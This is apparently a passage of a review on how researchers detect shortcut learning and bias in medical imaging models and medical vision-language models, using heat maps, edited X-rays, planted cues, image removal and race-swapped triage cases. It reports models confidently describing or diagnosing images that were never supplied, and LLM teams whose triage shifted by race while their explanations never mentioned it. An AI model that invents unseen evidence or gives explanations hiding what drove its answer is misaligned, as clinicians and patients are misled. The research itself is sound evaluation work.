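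A heat map marks the parts of an image that most influence a model's score. Many methods calculate it from the gradient, which is how much the score would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. Researchers have found visible shortcuts this way, but an expert has to look through many maps to find them.

Heat maps can also be misleading. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which heat maps barely changed after researchers replaced a model's weights with random numbers. Such maps mostly trace edges and other features of the image, and reveal little about how the model reached its score. When Gichoya and colleagues covered the regions that heat maps had highlighted for race, the AUC fell but was still at least 0.67, so the networks could also find information about race elsewhere in the image.

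Even an accurate saliency map shows only where the influential pixels are. If a glaucoma model's map highlighted the optic disc, it would look reassuring even if the model relied on the disc's size.

OSCAR, the method from *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, compares heat maps from three models, so it doesn't depend on a person recognising the cue. To test whether a model that detects pleural effusion uses the patient's sex, OSCAR compares it with a second model trained to predict sex and a third trained to detect effusion on data in which sex and effusion are unrelated. It divides each heat map into blocks and ranks the blocks by their average influence. It then takes each block's median rank across all test images, which gives one ranking per model.

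The main measure is a partial correlation. Any effusion model has to use the areas where fluid collects, so OSCAR first removes from the other two rankings whatever the balanced model's ranking can explain, then correlates what is left. A high value means that the tested model differs from the balanced one by giving more influence to the regions that reveal a patient's sex.

The training data in the X-ray experiment included 4,975 images of women with an effusion and 4,975 of men without one, but only 25 of women without an effusion and 25 of men with one. The partial correlation was 0.90 to 0.92 for one type of network and 0.76 to 0.80 for another, depending on how the researchers divided the images. It fell towards zero as they added more images of the two rarer kinds to the training data. In a similar experiment with brain scans and Alzheimer's disease, the partial correlation was 0.89.

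Probes were a worse guide in the same experiment. For the first type of network, the AUC for predicting sex from the representation was 0.924 in the biased model and 0.909 in the balanced one, although the balanced model was much more accurate for the worst-served patients. For the second type, the AUCs were 0.877 and 0.758, so the probe reflected some of the difference between the models.

The influential blocks in the X-rays were spread over much of the image. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* suggests that the shadow of breast tissue may partly explain this, but cautions that the models' behaviour may not have an explanation that makes sense to people. The evidence is still a correlation between locations, and two models can depend on the same region for different reasons. Any faults in the heat maps also affect OSCAR's results, and the method works only if the same block covers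 roughly the same anatomy in every image.

### Changing how strongly a model encodes age

To find out whether a model depends on an attribute, researchers can change how much information about it the model contains. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) do this in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, which introduces a method called ShorT. They gave a network for chest X-rays two outputs, one for disease and one for the patient's age, both fed by the same internal representation. During training, the errors of both outputs produce corrections to the shared part of the network. ShorT multiplies the correction from the age output by a factor λ, so that the total correction is proportional to

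−(∇*L*<sub>disease</sub> + λ∇*L*<sub>age</sub>),

where each *L* is an output's error and ∇ is its gradient with respect to the shared weights.

With a positive λ, the shared part learns to represent age more clearly. With λ at zero, the network trains only on the disease task. With a negative λ, the age output is still trained to predict age, but the shared part changes in ways that make this harder. The researchers trained five networks at each of 25 values of λ, for a total of 125.

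They then measured two things in every network. The first was how well a new probe could predict age from the frozen representation. In the ordinary effusion model, the probe's predictions were off by 11.9 years on average. Guessing the average age every time gave an average error of 13.6 years, and a network trained only to predict age gave 6.4 years.

The other measurement was a version of the fairness gap for continuous attributes such as age. Brown and colleagues fitted curves showing how the true and false positive rates changed with age, then averaged the steepness of the two curves. A value of 0 means no steady change with age, and 0.01 means performance changes by about 10% per decade of life.

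If the model uses age as a shortcut, networks with less information about age should have more equal error rates across ages. A larger age-prediction error means less information, so a shortcut should produce a negative correlation between age-prediction error and the gap in error rates. Brown and colleagues tested this on the NIH X-rays and on two altered versions of the training data. In one, they strengthened the link between age and effusion by dropping some older patients without effusion and younger patients with it. In the other, they balanced the ages.

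| Training data | Average age gap between patients with and without effusion | Rank correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Age link strengthened | 11.2 years | −0.668 | below 0.001 |
| Balanced | approximately none | 0.116 | 0.22 |

The correlation was strongest in the data where the researchers had created the strongest reason to use age, and they found no significant correlation after removing that reason. In the data with the strengthened link, the networks with the least information about age had about half the difference in error rates, and their AUC was only slightly lower. In the original data, reducing the information about age made error rates only slightly more equal and lowered the AUC.

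The experiment also gives direct evidence that how well a network encodes age is a poor measure of its fairness. Brown and colleagues compared networks trained on balanced data with networks trained on data with the strengthened link. A probe alone could not have distinguished the two groups, because the probes predicted age with similar errors, between 8.5 and 9.5 years. Yet performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age in the first group and 47% in the second.

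In CheXpert, ShorT found that models used race as a shortcut for detecting an enlarged heart. The correlation was 0.469. It was positive this time because the researchers measured encoding by the AUC for predicting race, which rises when a network encodes more information about race. Some of the networks were fairer than the original model and just as accurate.

Brown and colleagues also varied how much information about age a skin-condition model encoded, and found no consistent effect on how unequally it detected acne across ages (correlation −0.177, p = 0.075). Age had seemed a likely shortcut because patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, the model encoded age strongly, and it missed acne more often in older patients. They suggest other possible causes for the unequal errors, such as acne looking different in older patients, too few examples of it, or worse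 labels.

The acne experiment shows that strong encoding and unequal errors don't prove a shortcut, but it doesn't rule out a small one. Its correlation of −0.177 is not much weaker than the −0.224 that counted as a shortcut in the original X-ray data, although the two fall on opposite sides of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

For ShorT, Brown and colleagues define a shortcut more narrowly than most studies do, as an effect of the attribute that makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance. The test would miss a cue that caused the same number of errors at every age. The correlation doesn't measure how much harm a shortcut does, and it becomes unreliable if changing λ has little effect on the encoding or if some groups are too small for stable error rates.

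### Adding a disease to an existing X-ray

Cooke and colleagues built RoentMod, a tool that edits a real chest X-ray to add a finding described in a short text prompt, such as "right upper lobe mass". It combines an image generator already trained on MIMIC X-rays with a general image-editing method. Researchers can then run a diagnostic model on both versions of the X-ray. If adding fluid inside the lungs raises the model's hernia score, that score depends on something other than a hernia.

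This works only if the edit adds the right disease and little else. Two radiologists each examined 400 edited X-rays without knowing the prompts, and they considered 93% of the 800 realistic. Six of the eight findings appeared in 89% to 99% of the images that were supposed to show them. Emphysema appeared in 76% and lung nodules in 70%, so Cooke and colleagues left both out of the later experiments.

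The tool also added findings that nobody had asked for. An enlarged heart appeared in 92% of the images edited to show pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs), which is medically plausible because heart failure often causes the fluid. But it also appeared in 35% to 50% of the images edited to show each of the other findings. If a model's score for an enlarged heart rises after such an edit, the model may be correctly detecting an enlarged heart that the tool added.

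The researchers tested four existing models on MIMIC X-rays with no recorded findings. For every model, adding one disease to an image changed the scores for other diseases. They measured these changes in percentiles, meaning how far an image moved up in a ranking of X-rays by the model's score for a disease. ElixrB, a foundation model for chest X-rays, had the largest shifts, with its scores for pneumonia or pulmonary oedema rising by 58 to 75 percentiles. Ark+, another foundation model, was the least affected, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for every other finding by 20 to 58 percentiles.

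Cooke and colleagues interpret this as a shortcut in which signs of any one disease raise the scores for all diseases. Some of the increases are medically reasonable. A lung mass and pneumonia can both appear as white areas, and pneumonia is common in people with lung cancer, so a radiologist who sees a mass might also consider pneumonia more likely. An increase in the hernia score is harder to justify, because neither a lung mass nor fluid in the lungs makes a hernia visible.

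They then trained a new model on real NIH X-rays and edited ones. The table compares its AUC with that of a public model trained only on real NIH X-rays. CheXpert has no label for hernia.

| Finding | NIH, real only | NIH, with edits | CheXpert, real only | CheXpert, with edits | PadChest, real only | PadChest, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.907 | 0.950 | 0.734 | 0.798 | 0.890 | 0.907 |
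| Pulmonary oedema | 0.766 | 0.901 | 0.702 | 0.762 | 0.762 | 0.796 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.862 | 0.909 | 0.822 | 0.851 | 0.832 | 0.847 |
| Pneumonia | 0.678 | 0.746 | 0.525 | 0.549 | 0.664 | 0.675 |
| Hernia | 0.820 | 0.922 | – | – | 0.784 | 0.898 |
| Lung mass | 0.810 | 0.854 | 0.565 | 0.578 | 0.841 | 0.833 |

The AUC rose in all but one comparison, but most of the gains outside the NIH data were small. The table doesn't establish that the gains came from removing a shortcut. The image generator had learned from a Boston hospital's X-rays, so the edited images may have given the new model information about a second hospital. Other differences in how the two models were built could also have contributed.

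In a repeat of the editing test, the new model's scores for unrelated diseases changed much less. This is encouraging, but the model had been trained on the same kind of edited images. It also had a new bias. It tended to score one disease too low when another was present, because every edited X-ray in training had exactly one added disease.

The radiologists could judge only what they could see, but a generated image may also contain changes too faint for a person to notice that still affect a network. Cooke and colleagues list this among the limits of their study. They also checked numerically whether an edited X-ray still resembled the original patient, but the results depended on which network they used to compare the images. A useful control would be to run the editor without adding a disease and check whether the diagnostic scores still change. Written records are easier to edit cleanly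 because a researcher can change a patient's stated race without changing any other word.

### Planting a cue in the training data

In all these tests, researchers have to infer whether the model uses the cue. For *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) built known cues into training sets to find out which ones networks would adopt. Using breast MRI scans of more than 900 patients with confirmed cancer, they trained networks to tell whether a single slice contained a tumour. In each experiment, they took all the slices with tumours from one kind of patient or scanner and all the slices without tumours from another. The validation data, used to choose the best network, had the same link between tumours and the kind of patient or scanner, but the test data, from 150 other patients, did not.

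| Planted cue | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (600 training patients) | 76% | 82% |
| Ethnicity | 85% | 72% |
| Menopausal status | 85% | 71% |
| Planned type of surgery | 70% | 74% |
| Strength of the scanner's magnet | 99% | 52% |
| Image upright or upside down | 100% | 52% |

These figures are for a ResNet-50, a widely used image network. A transformer also had a test accuracy of 52% to 55% for the last two cues. Both networks had learned almost nothing useful about tumours, but a developer who checked only validation accuracy would have thought them nearly perfect. Won and colleagues repeated these two experiments ten times with different patients and got similar results.

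Slices from the weaker and stronger scanners look the same to a person, so looking at the images would not have revealed the problem. The patient characteristics had a milder effect. A network trained on only 150 patients without a planted cue reached 77% test accuracy, so the 72% with ethnicity as the planted cue is a modest loss.

In this experiment, every tumour came from one scanner and every healthy slice from another, which is a more extreme split than in most hospital data. The experiment shows that a network will use the scanner as a cue when it perfectly predicts the label in training, but not how much a network would rely on the scanner if the link were weak. Researchers can also use the experiment to check detection methods, because they know which cue the networks have learned.

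### How often different detectors agree

Because each method misses different things, a developer might run several and trust the result if they agree. *ShortKit-ML* tried this on chest X-rays, applying 13 detectors to the representations of seven networks on CheXpert and four on MIMIC. The detectors included probes, methods that group similar representations together, and comparisons of predictions between groups of patients.

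For sex, six to eight of the 13 detectors gave a positive result on CheXpert and five or six on MIMIC. But three of the 13 also gave false alarms on artificial data. Of the other ten, three to five gave a positive result for sex on CheXpert and two or three on MIMIC. For age and race, three or four of the ten did so on CheXpert and two on MIMIC. In most cases, more than half of these ten detectors found nothing.

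The probes in *ShortKit-ML* easily found sex but missed race, which several other detectors flagged. *ShortKit-ML* suggests that information about race is spread through the representation in a way that a simple weighted sum can't recover. If so, a negative result from a probe would be unreliable too. Glocker and colleagues' probes did find race in CheXpert, with AUCs near 0.8, but they were trained on about 76,000 images, whereas *ShortKit-ML* used 2,000 images in all. *ShortKit-ML* also counts a detector as positive only if it passes a fixed threshold, so a weak signal can be missed.

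These thresholds may also explain why, in every network, exactly the same detectors were positive for age as for race, although the two attributes have little in common. *ShortKit-ML* treats this as a sign that yes-or-no results hide real differences, not as a finding about age or race.

Some detectors also seem to work only when a cue is very prominent. One that relies on errors during training found three known links with gender in photographs of celebrities' faces but nothing in the X-rays, so its failure to find a shortcut in X-rays is weak evidence that none exists. Many of the detectors measure whether a model encodes an attribute, so even if those detectors all agreed, they would not show whether the model uses the attribute for its diagnosis.

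### Repair as a test of the diagnosis

If a model relies on a cue, reducing its access to that cue should improve its results on patients for whom the cue is misleading. Müller and Berens tested this when they compared remedies. They chose CheXpert training images so that 95% had the same pairing of sex and pleural effusion status, then tested the models on the ordinary test set and on one with the pairing reversed.

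Several of the remedies divide the network's representation into two parts, *z*<sub>1</sub> for the disease and *z*<sub>2</sub> for the patient's sex. Training minimises

*L*<sub>class</sub> + λ*D*(*z*<sub>1</sub>, *z*<sub>2</sub>),

where *L*<sub>class</sub> is the average error in predicting disease and sex, *D* measures how strongly the two parts depend on each other, and λ sets how much this matters. One choice for *D* is distance correlation, which is zero only when the two parts are independent. Another is mutual information, the quantity behind utility in G-AUDIT. Adversarial training is a different approach, which uses the same kind of reversed correction as ShorT with a negative λ.

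The last column of the table shows how accurately a simple classifier could predict sex from the part of the representation used for diagnosis. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

| Remedy | AUC, ordinary test | AUC, reversed test | Accuracy for predicting sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% |
| Rebalancing the training data | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% |
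| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% |

The rise from 0.46 to about 0.85 is strong evidence that the original model relied on sex or on something closely related to it. Rebalancing alone produced nearly all of this rise. Sex was still fairly easy to predict from the rebalanced model's representation, but the model no longer relied much on that information.

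An unsuccessful repair is harder to interpret. Distance correlation without rebalancing barely raised the AUC on the reversed test. A researcher who had tried only that method might have concluded that sex was not the problem, when the method had failed to remove the cue.

Separating the two parts helped more in retinal scans, where Müller and Berens had added an artificial image filter as the cue. On the reversed test, the AUC was 0.74 without a remedy, 0.90 with rebalancing, and 0.98 with both rebalancing and distance correlation. The first two figures varied considerably between training runs.

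Knowing where a cue is doesn't always make it possible to remove it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* reduced the influence of the regions that OSCAR had linked to the shortcut, without retraining the model. In photographs of faces, this raised one network's accuracy for the group it classified least accurately from 21% to 75%. In chest X-rays, the same type of network improved only from 26% to 30%, and another fell from 35% to 33%. The cue in the X-rays was probably too widespread, and fluid around the lungs does not always appear in the same place.

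Müller and Berens also warn that a model may switch to another shortcut after a repair removes the first one. Their benchmark can test only attributes that someone has chosen and that are on record for the patients, and OSCAR, ShorT and *ShortKit-ML* have the same limitation.

Changing how a model is trained can reduce bias even when no one has identified the cue responsible. In *Drop the shortcuts*, Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024) trained models on X-rays that they had randomly rotated, slanted, shrunk and warped. Differences in error rates fell by about 5% between racial groups, 14% between age groups and 22% between the sexes, and the models' representations contained less information about all three attributes. But these distortions affect many features at once, so the improvement doesn't reveal which cue the original models had used.

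Generated images can suggest cues that nobody had thought of. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), experts described how generated chest X-rays changed as a race classifier's score rose. For example, the collarbones sat lower relative to the tops of the lungs as the score for Black patients increased. This could reflect anatomy, but the apparent position of the collarbones also depends on posture and on the direction of the X-ray beam. In the study's data, the beam passed from front to back in 76% of the images of White patients and 69% of those of Black patients. Comparing only X-rays taken in the same direction, with patients in the same posture, would help separate the effect of anatomy from the effects of posture and beam direction.

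## Experiments on language models whose training data are not public

Companies that sell language models rarely publish their training data. A statistical audit needs a table of labels and attributes, and a masking experiment needs the training images, so outsiders can run neither on models such as GPT or Gemini. They usually can't train a probe either, because the provider's interface returns the model's answers but not its internal representations. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, allow probes, but most also come without their training data. Testers therefore change one part of the input, such as the picture or the patient's race, and see whether the answer changes. Many of these tests concern vision-language models, which take a picture and a written question.

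### A shortcut in the model or a flaw in the question

A model that answers an image question correctly without the image may be relying on a flaw in the question. If the right option is much longer than the others, anyone used to multiple-choice exams can guess it. This inflates the score, but the problem is limited to the exam, because a doctor who asks about an X-ray doesn't supply five options. A shortcut learned in training is more serious, because a model that reports pneumonia whenever someone asks about pneumonia will do the same in a hospital. The model may also have seen the questions and answers during training, as many exam collections are on the public web.

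One way to find flawed questions is to give them to a model that can't see the images. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (June 2026) tested this with 2,548 yes-or-no questions. MedGemma-27B-text, which received only the text, answered 55.3% correctly. Two of the five vision-language models, LLaVA-Med-7B (47.9%) and Mistral-Small-4-119B (46.6%), did worse. In 452 of the questions, the finding was always present, so the text-only model scored 91.8% on them, and always answering "yes" would have scored 100%.

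Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity (the share of sick patients a model detects) and specificity, corrects for this because giving the same answer to every question scores 50%. On the questions that require the image, the text-only model scored 53.0%, and the best vision-language model, Gemma-4-26B, scored 63.4%. Balanced accuracy also revealed that LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question.

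In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-only model with 3 billion parameters on the public questions of ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with all the images removed. On held-out test questions, it beat every leading vision-language model they compared it with, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It can't have learned to read X-rays, so the answers must be predictable from patterns in the text. The commercial models may not have used the same patterns, since they were not necessarily trained on those questions.

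Training can also teach a model to neglect the image. Cohere Labs' *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There* describes models trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. The version trained with images had the highest accuracy, 58.8%, but the lowest score for sensitivity to the image, 39.8%.

### Medical image questions without the image

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on questions from two medical journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM, 743 questions) and *JAMA* (1,141). Each question combines a short case description with one or more images. Clinicians helped select 175 NEJM questions that nobody should be able to answer without the images. Guessing would get 20% of these right and about 25% of the *JAMA* questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with and without the images for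 five of the models. The sixth, DeepSeek-VL2, did poorly both with and without them.

| Model | NEJM, with / without | JAMA, with / without | 175 image-dependent questions, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81 / 68 | 87 / 83 | 66 / 38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80 / 65 | 85 / 75 | 67 / 37 |
| o3 | 81 / 67 | 85 / 83 | 62 / 38 |
| o4-mini | 76 / 66 | 80 / 78 | 59 / 34 |
| GPT-4o | 67 / 37 | 70 / 69 | 46 / 3 |

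The 175 selected questions are better evidence of a problem than the JAMA scores, because a good doctor could often diagnose the JAMA cases from their detailed descriptions. GPT-5 answered 66 of the 175 questions correctly without the picture, when guessing would yield about 35. GPT-4o scored only 3% because it usually refused to answer. A doctor would want it to refuse when an image is missing, but the benchmark counts each refusal as an error.

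These models are now more than a year old. Asadi and colleagues tested the next generation in March 2026, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Across six benchmarks, three of them medical or biological, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average when they received no images. The drop differed widely among three models on MedXpertQA-MM, a medical set of 2,000 questions with five options each. Without images, Gemini 3 Pro fell from 78%, the highest score of the three, to 38%, the lowest. GPT-5.1 fell from 66% to 44%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 66% to 49%.

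The models also often failed to mention that the image was missing. Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images they never supplied, such as one about the type of fracture in a chest X-ray. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. When Gemini 3 Pro had to describe and diagnose missing medical images, it named a disease more often than it reported a normal result, and its diagnoses included heart attacks and melanoma. If an upload failed in a hospital, such a model could return a diagnosis with no sign that the image was missing.

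GPT-5.1 scored lower when the researchers told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess. Benchmark designers often use that instruction to find questions that don't need the image, so they may miss some.

Asadi and colleagues propose removing every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without its image. For MedXpertQA-MM, this left 514 of the 2,000 questions, and GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 66% to 41%. But the procedure would also remove many good questions. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the questions, even if no question contained a clue to its answer. The procedure also removes questions that a model can legitimately answer from the case description, so the remaining ones may be harder as well as less flawed.

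The problem also occurs in Polish. In *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026), models generally did better on image questions when the image was removed than when the question text was removed. Most also did worse on image questions than on text-only ones, although human examinees find the two about equally difficult.

### Changing the answer options

Models can answer some exam questions from the answer options alone. *PersianMedQA* (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash only the four options, and the model chose correctly 35.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In medical ethics, models reached 46.8%, partly because options such as withholding information from a patient are easy to rule out. It isn't a flaw for a model to know that doctors shouldn't withhold information, but a question that tests only this barely measures its ethical reasoning.

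*MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much clues in the answer options matter by editing the options while keeping the question, image and correct answer the same. It draws on 7,706 image questions from six collections. Across 13 configurations of open models, average accuracy was 62.6% with the question, image and options, 54.0% without the image and 29.7% with the options alone.

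| Clue removed from the options | Questions | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer is uniquely long or specific | 306 | −6.6 |
| Only the correct answer gives a place, direction or similar detail | 101 | −4.8 |
| Wrong answers contain words such as "always" or "never" | 101 | −3.5 |

Rewriting a question may make it harder, so the researchers checked which options the models switched to. After the edits for length, the models chose the rewritten wrong answers 9.5 points more often and the untouched wrong answers 2.9 points less often. If the questions had only become harder, the errors would probably have spread more evenly. However, lengthening a wrong answer can also make it more medically plausible, in which case choosing it is an ordinary mistake.

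The researchers also assembled 1,000 questions with fewer clues. Without images, models answered 5.2% of these correctly, far below the roughly 20% expected from guessing. This suggests that the selection favoured questions these models happened to get wrong, so a new model might score higher even if it found no clues.

Gu and colleagues changed the answer options in their 175 image-dependent questions. Shuffling the options lowered GPT-5's accuracy without images from 38% to 32%, a difference of ten questions, much of which could be due to chance. When they replaced all four wrong answers with answers from unrelated questions, GPT-5's accuracy fell to 20%, the guessing rate, without the images and rose from 66% to 91% with them.

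The rise is unsurprising, since unrelated diagnoses are easy to reject when the picture is available. The fall is more informative because many of these questions ask only for the diagnosis, so the original options are the only text that identifies the case. GPT-5 may have memorised the set of options or inferred which disease an examiner would list alongside those alternatives. Unrelated options would defeat both strategies, so the test can't distinguish between them.

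*None of the Others* (2025) tested memorisation in general exam questions by replacing the correct answer with "None of the other answers". Accuracy fell by 10% to 92.5%, depending on the model and the question set, and by more than 85% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, an already old model. Some models did worse than guessing, possibly because they had learned that this option is rarely correct. In that case, their low scores wouldn't show that they had memorised the original answers.

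### Covering, swapping and erasing the evidence

Withholding an image removes everything in it, so to find out whether a model uses the signs of a disease, testers have to change those signs and leave the rest of the image alone.

In the chest X-ray study with the text-only model, the researchers replaced each X-ray with another patient's. Three of the five vision-language models and a simpler image classifier clearly used the image. When the new patient had the opposite diagnosis, these four systems changed 48% to 60% of their originally correct answers, although all of those answers were now wrong. When the diagnosis was the same, they still changed 18% to 26%. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the systems scored 50% to 73%.

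The researchers also blacked out the region that a radiologist had marked as showing the disease. Gemma-4-26B then changed 30% of its correct answers, compared with 10% when they blacked out an equally large area elsewhere in the X-ray. The marked region therefore affected the model's answers, but most of the correct ones stayed the same without it. Some findings had more than one marked region, and the mask covered only one, so part of the evidence remained in those images.

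*SHOVIR* (Ruffini, Salmé and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to models that write whole radiology reports. It used X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and PadChest in which boxes mark the location of each finding, and compared each model's reports before and after covering a box. The paper defines a direct shortcut as reporting a finding that is covered, and a contextual shortcut as no longer reporting a visible finding because a different disease nearby is covered.

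Shortcut behaviour varied greatly among eight models and across datasets. The models that wrote the best reports by the usual measures did not always rely most on the correct region. A contextual shortcut may sometimes be sensible, though, because one disease can make another more likely.

A black box also makes an image look abnormal. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, instead had software fill the diseased area with realistic tissue. As a control, they made an edit of the same shape elsewhere and left the disease visible. Their main measure, the evidence sensitivity gap (ESG), is

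ESG = P(denied | disease erased) − P(denied | control edit),

where "denied" means that the model answers that the finding is absent or refers the case to someone else. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, as does one that denies the finding whenever it detects editing. A model that responds perfectly to the disease scores 1.

The November 2026 test covered nine commercial models and 507 cases, including colonoscopy pictures, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and brain scans. A lesion appeared in 219 of the cases.

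| Model | Correct when the lesion is visible | Finding reported after erasure | Finding reported in unedited images without a lesion | ESG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 41% | 9% | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87% | 48% | 17% | 0.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 52% | 27% | 0.38 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 83% | 52% | 26% | 0.34 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86% | 52% | 23% | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86% | 54% | 24% | 0.33 |
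| GPT-6.1 Sol | 89% | 59% | 31% | 0.32 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89% | 59% | 28% | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87% | 62% | 28% | 0.27 |

The nine models perform nearly equally when the lesion is visible, but they differ by about 20 points when it has been erased. When the researchers showed them a plain grey image, none reported a finding and all asked for a better image. So something left in the images after the lesion was erased must have prompted their answers, rather than the question alone.

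The grey-image result is also much better than the invented descriptions from early 2026, but the comparison isn't fair because the newer test's instructions explicitly allowed a model to request a better image. Asadi and colleagues gave no such instructions.

The software did not always erase the disease completely. A radiologist and a gastroenterologist examined 36 of the erased images without knowing which images in their set had been edited, and still saw the disease in 16 of them. The nine models together reported the disease 43% of the time (95% interval 32% to 56%) on the 20 images that the two doctors accepted as free of it, and 65% of the time on the other 16. The table therefore somewhat overstates the problem, but incomplete erasure accounts for only part of it. These readings are interim because more radiologists are still examining the images.

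Gurram and colleagues also trained a small model on images with erased lesions. The trained model reported only 10% of the erased findings while recognising 85% of the visible ones. But it did no better than the original model on 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy frames. Each pair came from one patient, with a polyp in view in only one of the two frames. Good results on edited images may therefore not carry over to unedited ones.

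### Changing only the patient's race or sex

In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) changed only the patient's stated race in 120 emergency cases built from MIMIC-IV-ED, a public database of real visits. Models assigned each case a level on the Emergency Severity Index, from 1 (most urgent) to 5.

The researchers tested five open-weight model families: Qwen3, Mistral, MedGemma, Phi-4 and Llama. They tested each alone and as a team of five copies that discussed the case for two rounds before a final step combined their answers. Depending on the team's arrangement, each copy could read all the others, only its two neighbours in a ring, only the one before it in a chain, or messages routed through a central copy.

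When a model answered alone, changing "White" to "Black" altered the triage level in 6% to 11% of readings. Most of these changes assigned the Black patient a more urgent level. Llama raised the urgency 99 times and lowered it 11 times, while Phi-4 raised it 63 times and lowered it 26 times.

Discussion did not remove the shift. Each of the 20 combinations of model and arrangement ran three times, and in 57 of the 60 runs Black patients received more urgent triage on average. In the other three there was no difference. The average gap over the 20 combinations was 0.044 of a level in both the copies' independent answers and the teams' final decisions, so discussion seems to have left the bias about the same. *Disparity Laundering* emphasises that every model has an arrangement that widens its gap, but most of these increases are very small.

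A gap of 0.044 amounts to about five patients in 120 moving up one level. The runs also all used the same cases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 60 independent experiments would provide.

Emergency departments that compared only accuracy would have missed the shift. Suppose the correct level is 3 and a model assigns level 4 to the White version of a case and level 2 to the Black version. Both answers are off by one level, so the model is equally accurate for both versions, although it places one patient two levels ahead of the other. For every model in the study, the average error for Black and White versions differed by at most 0.034 of a level.

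Comparing different patients also makes small gaps hard to detect. If triage levels vary between patients with a standard deviation of 0.8, the difference between the averages of 120 Black and 120 White patients has a standard error of 0.8 × √(2/120) = 0.10. A real gap of 0.044 would be too small to distinguish from random variation. Matched pairs avoid most of this variation because both versions describe the same patient. Averages can also hide changes that cancel out. If five patients moved up a level and five moved down a level because of their race, the group averages would be equal.

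The models' explanations didn't reveal the cause either. In a repeat with Qwen3 and Mistral in which every copy had to give reasons, the final triage differed between the two versions in 62 of 720 pairs. None of the 1,983 explanations for these pairs mentioned race. Removing all mentions of race before the final step barely changed the gap, because the copies' proposed triage levels already reflected the gap. Asking each copy to correct its own bias made the gap larger in 17 of the 20 combinations. Leaving race out of the case from the start necessarily eliminates the gap, and in this experiment it reduced accuracy only slightly. In real records, though, other details may indicate a patient's race.

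By contrast, the final decisions showed no disparity between men and women. But in teams with a central copy, a difference in recommended imaging appeared after the first round of discussion, and it favoured men in all ten cases where the gap changed. Ten cases are too few to say how common this is.

Results for race are similar in tests of single models. Wang, Wang and Yang compare their figures with an emergency-triage audit by Young and Matthews (2026). In that audit, changing the patient's description altered about 12% of the strongest model's decisions, with roughly twice as many changes in one direction as in the other. They also cite Omar and colleagues (2025), who varied only the demographic description in emergency cases and found that language models recommended more urgent or more invasive care for marginalised patients.

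These race results don't cover the newest commercial models, such as GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, which outsiders can use only through their providers. Wang, Wang and Yang ran every model on their own computers so that no text derived from patients would reach an outside company.

### When a changed answer is justified

A model should sometimes give different answers for different patients. Abdominal pain in a young woman may be a sign of a pregnancy outside the womb, so a model would be wrong to give the same advice if the patient's sex were changed to male. *MedQA-MM* therefore judges clues one question at a time and allows for cases where the diagnosis depends on age or sex. To test the effect of sex, Wang, Wang and Yang chose 118 cases in which it should make no difference.

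A change in triage is harder to defend when only the word for a patient's race differs. Even then, the changed answer may be closer to the right one. The models tended to rate patients as less urgent than the hospital had, so moving Black patients up slightly reduced the average error for them in four of the five models. But the change also gave more Black than White patients a level that was too urgent. In a crowded emergency department, that would delay other patients' care because of race instead of medical need.

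## Tests on patients from other hospitals

The camera used or the presence of a ruler may help predict cancer at one clinic but not at another. Testing a model at another clinic, called external validation, can therefore show whether it depends on such local cues. It measures this dependence directly, whereas the scrambling formula only estimates it.

The task and the meaning of the label must be the same at both hospitals. If "positive" means a biopsy-proven cancer at one hospital and a suspicious mammogram at the other, the two AUCs measure different things. The scanners, the staff's habits and the patients should differ, because they will differ at the next hospital that uses the model. The researchers must also finalize the model before testing it on the outside patients. If they try ten versions on those patients and report the best one, the patients have become part of the development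 data.

### Why the AUC falls

The cause of a fall in AUC is hard to identify. Ordinary overfitting is the easiest cause to rule out, because it would lower the internal AUC too. To check whether different labeling standards caused the fall, researchers can relabel one dataset by the other's standard and repeat the test.

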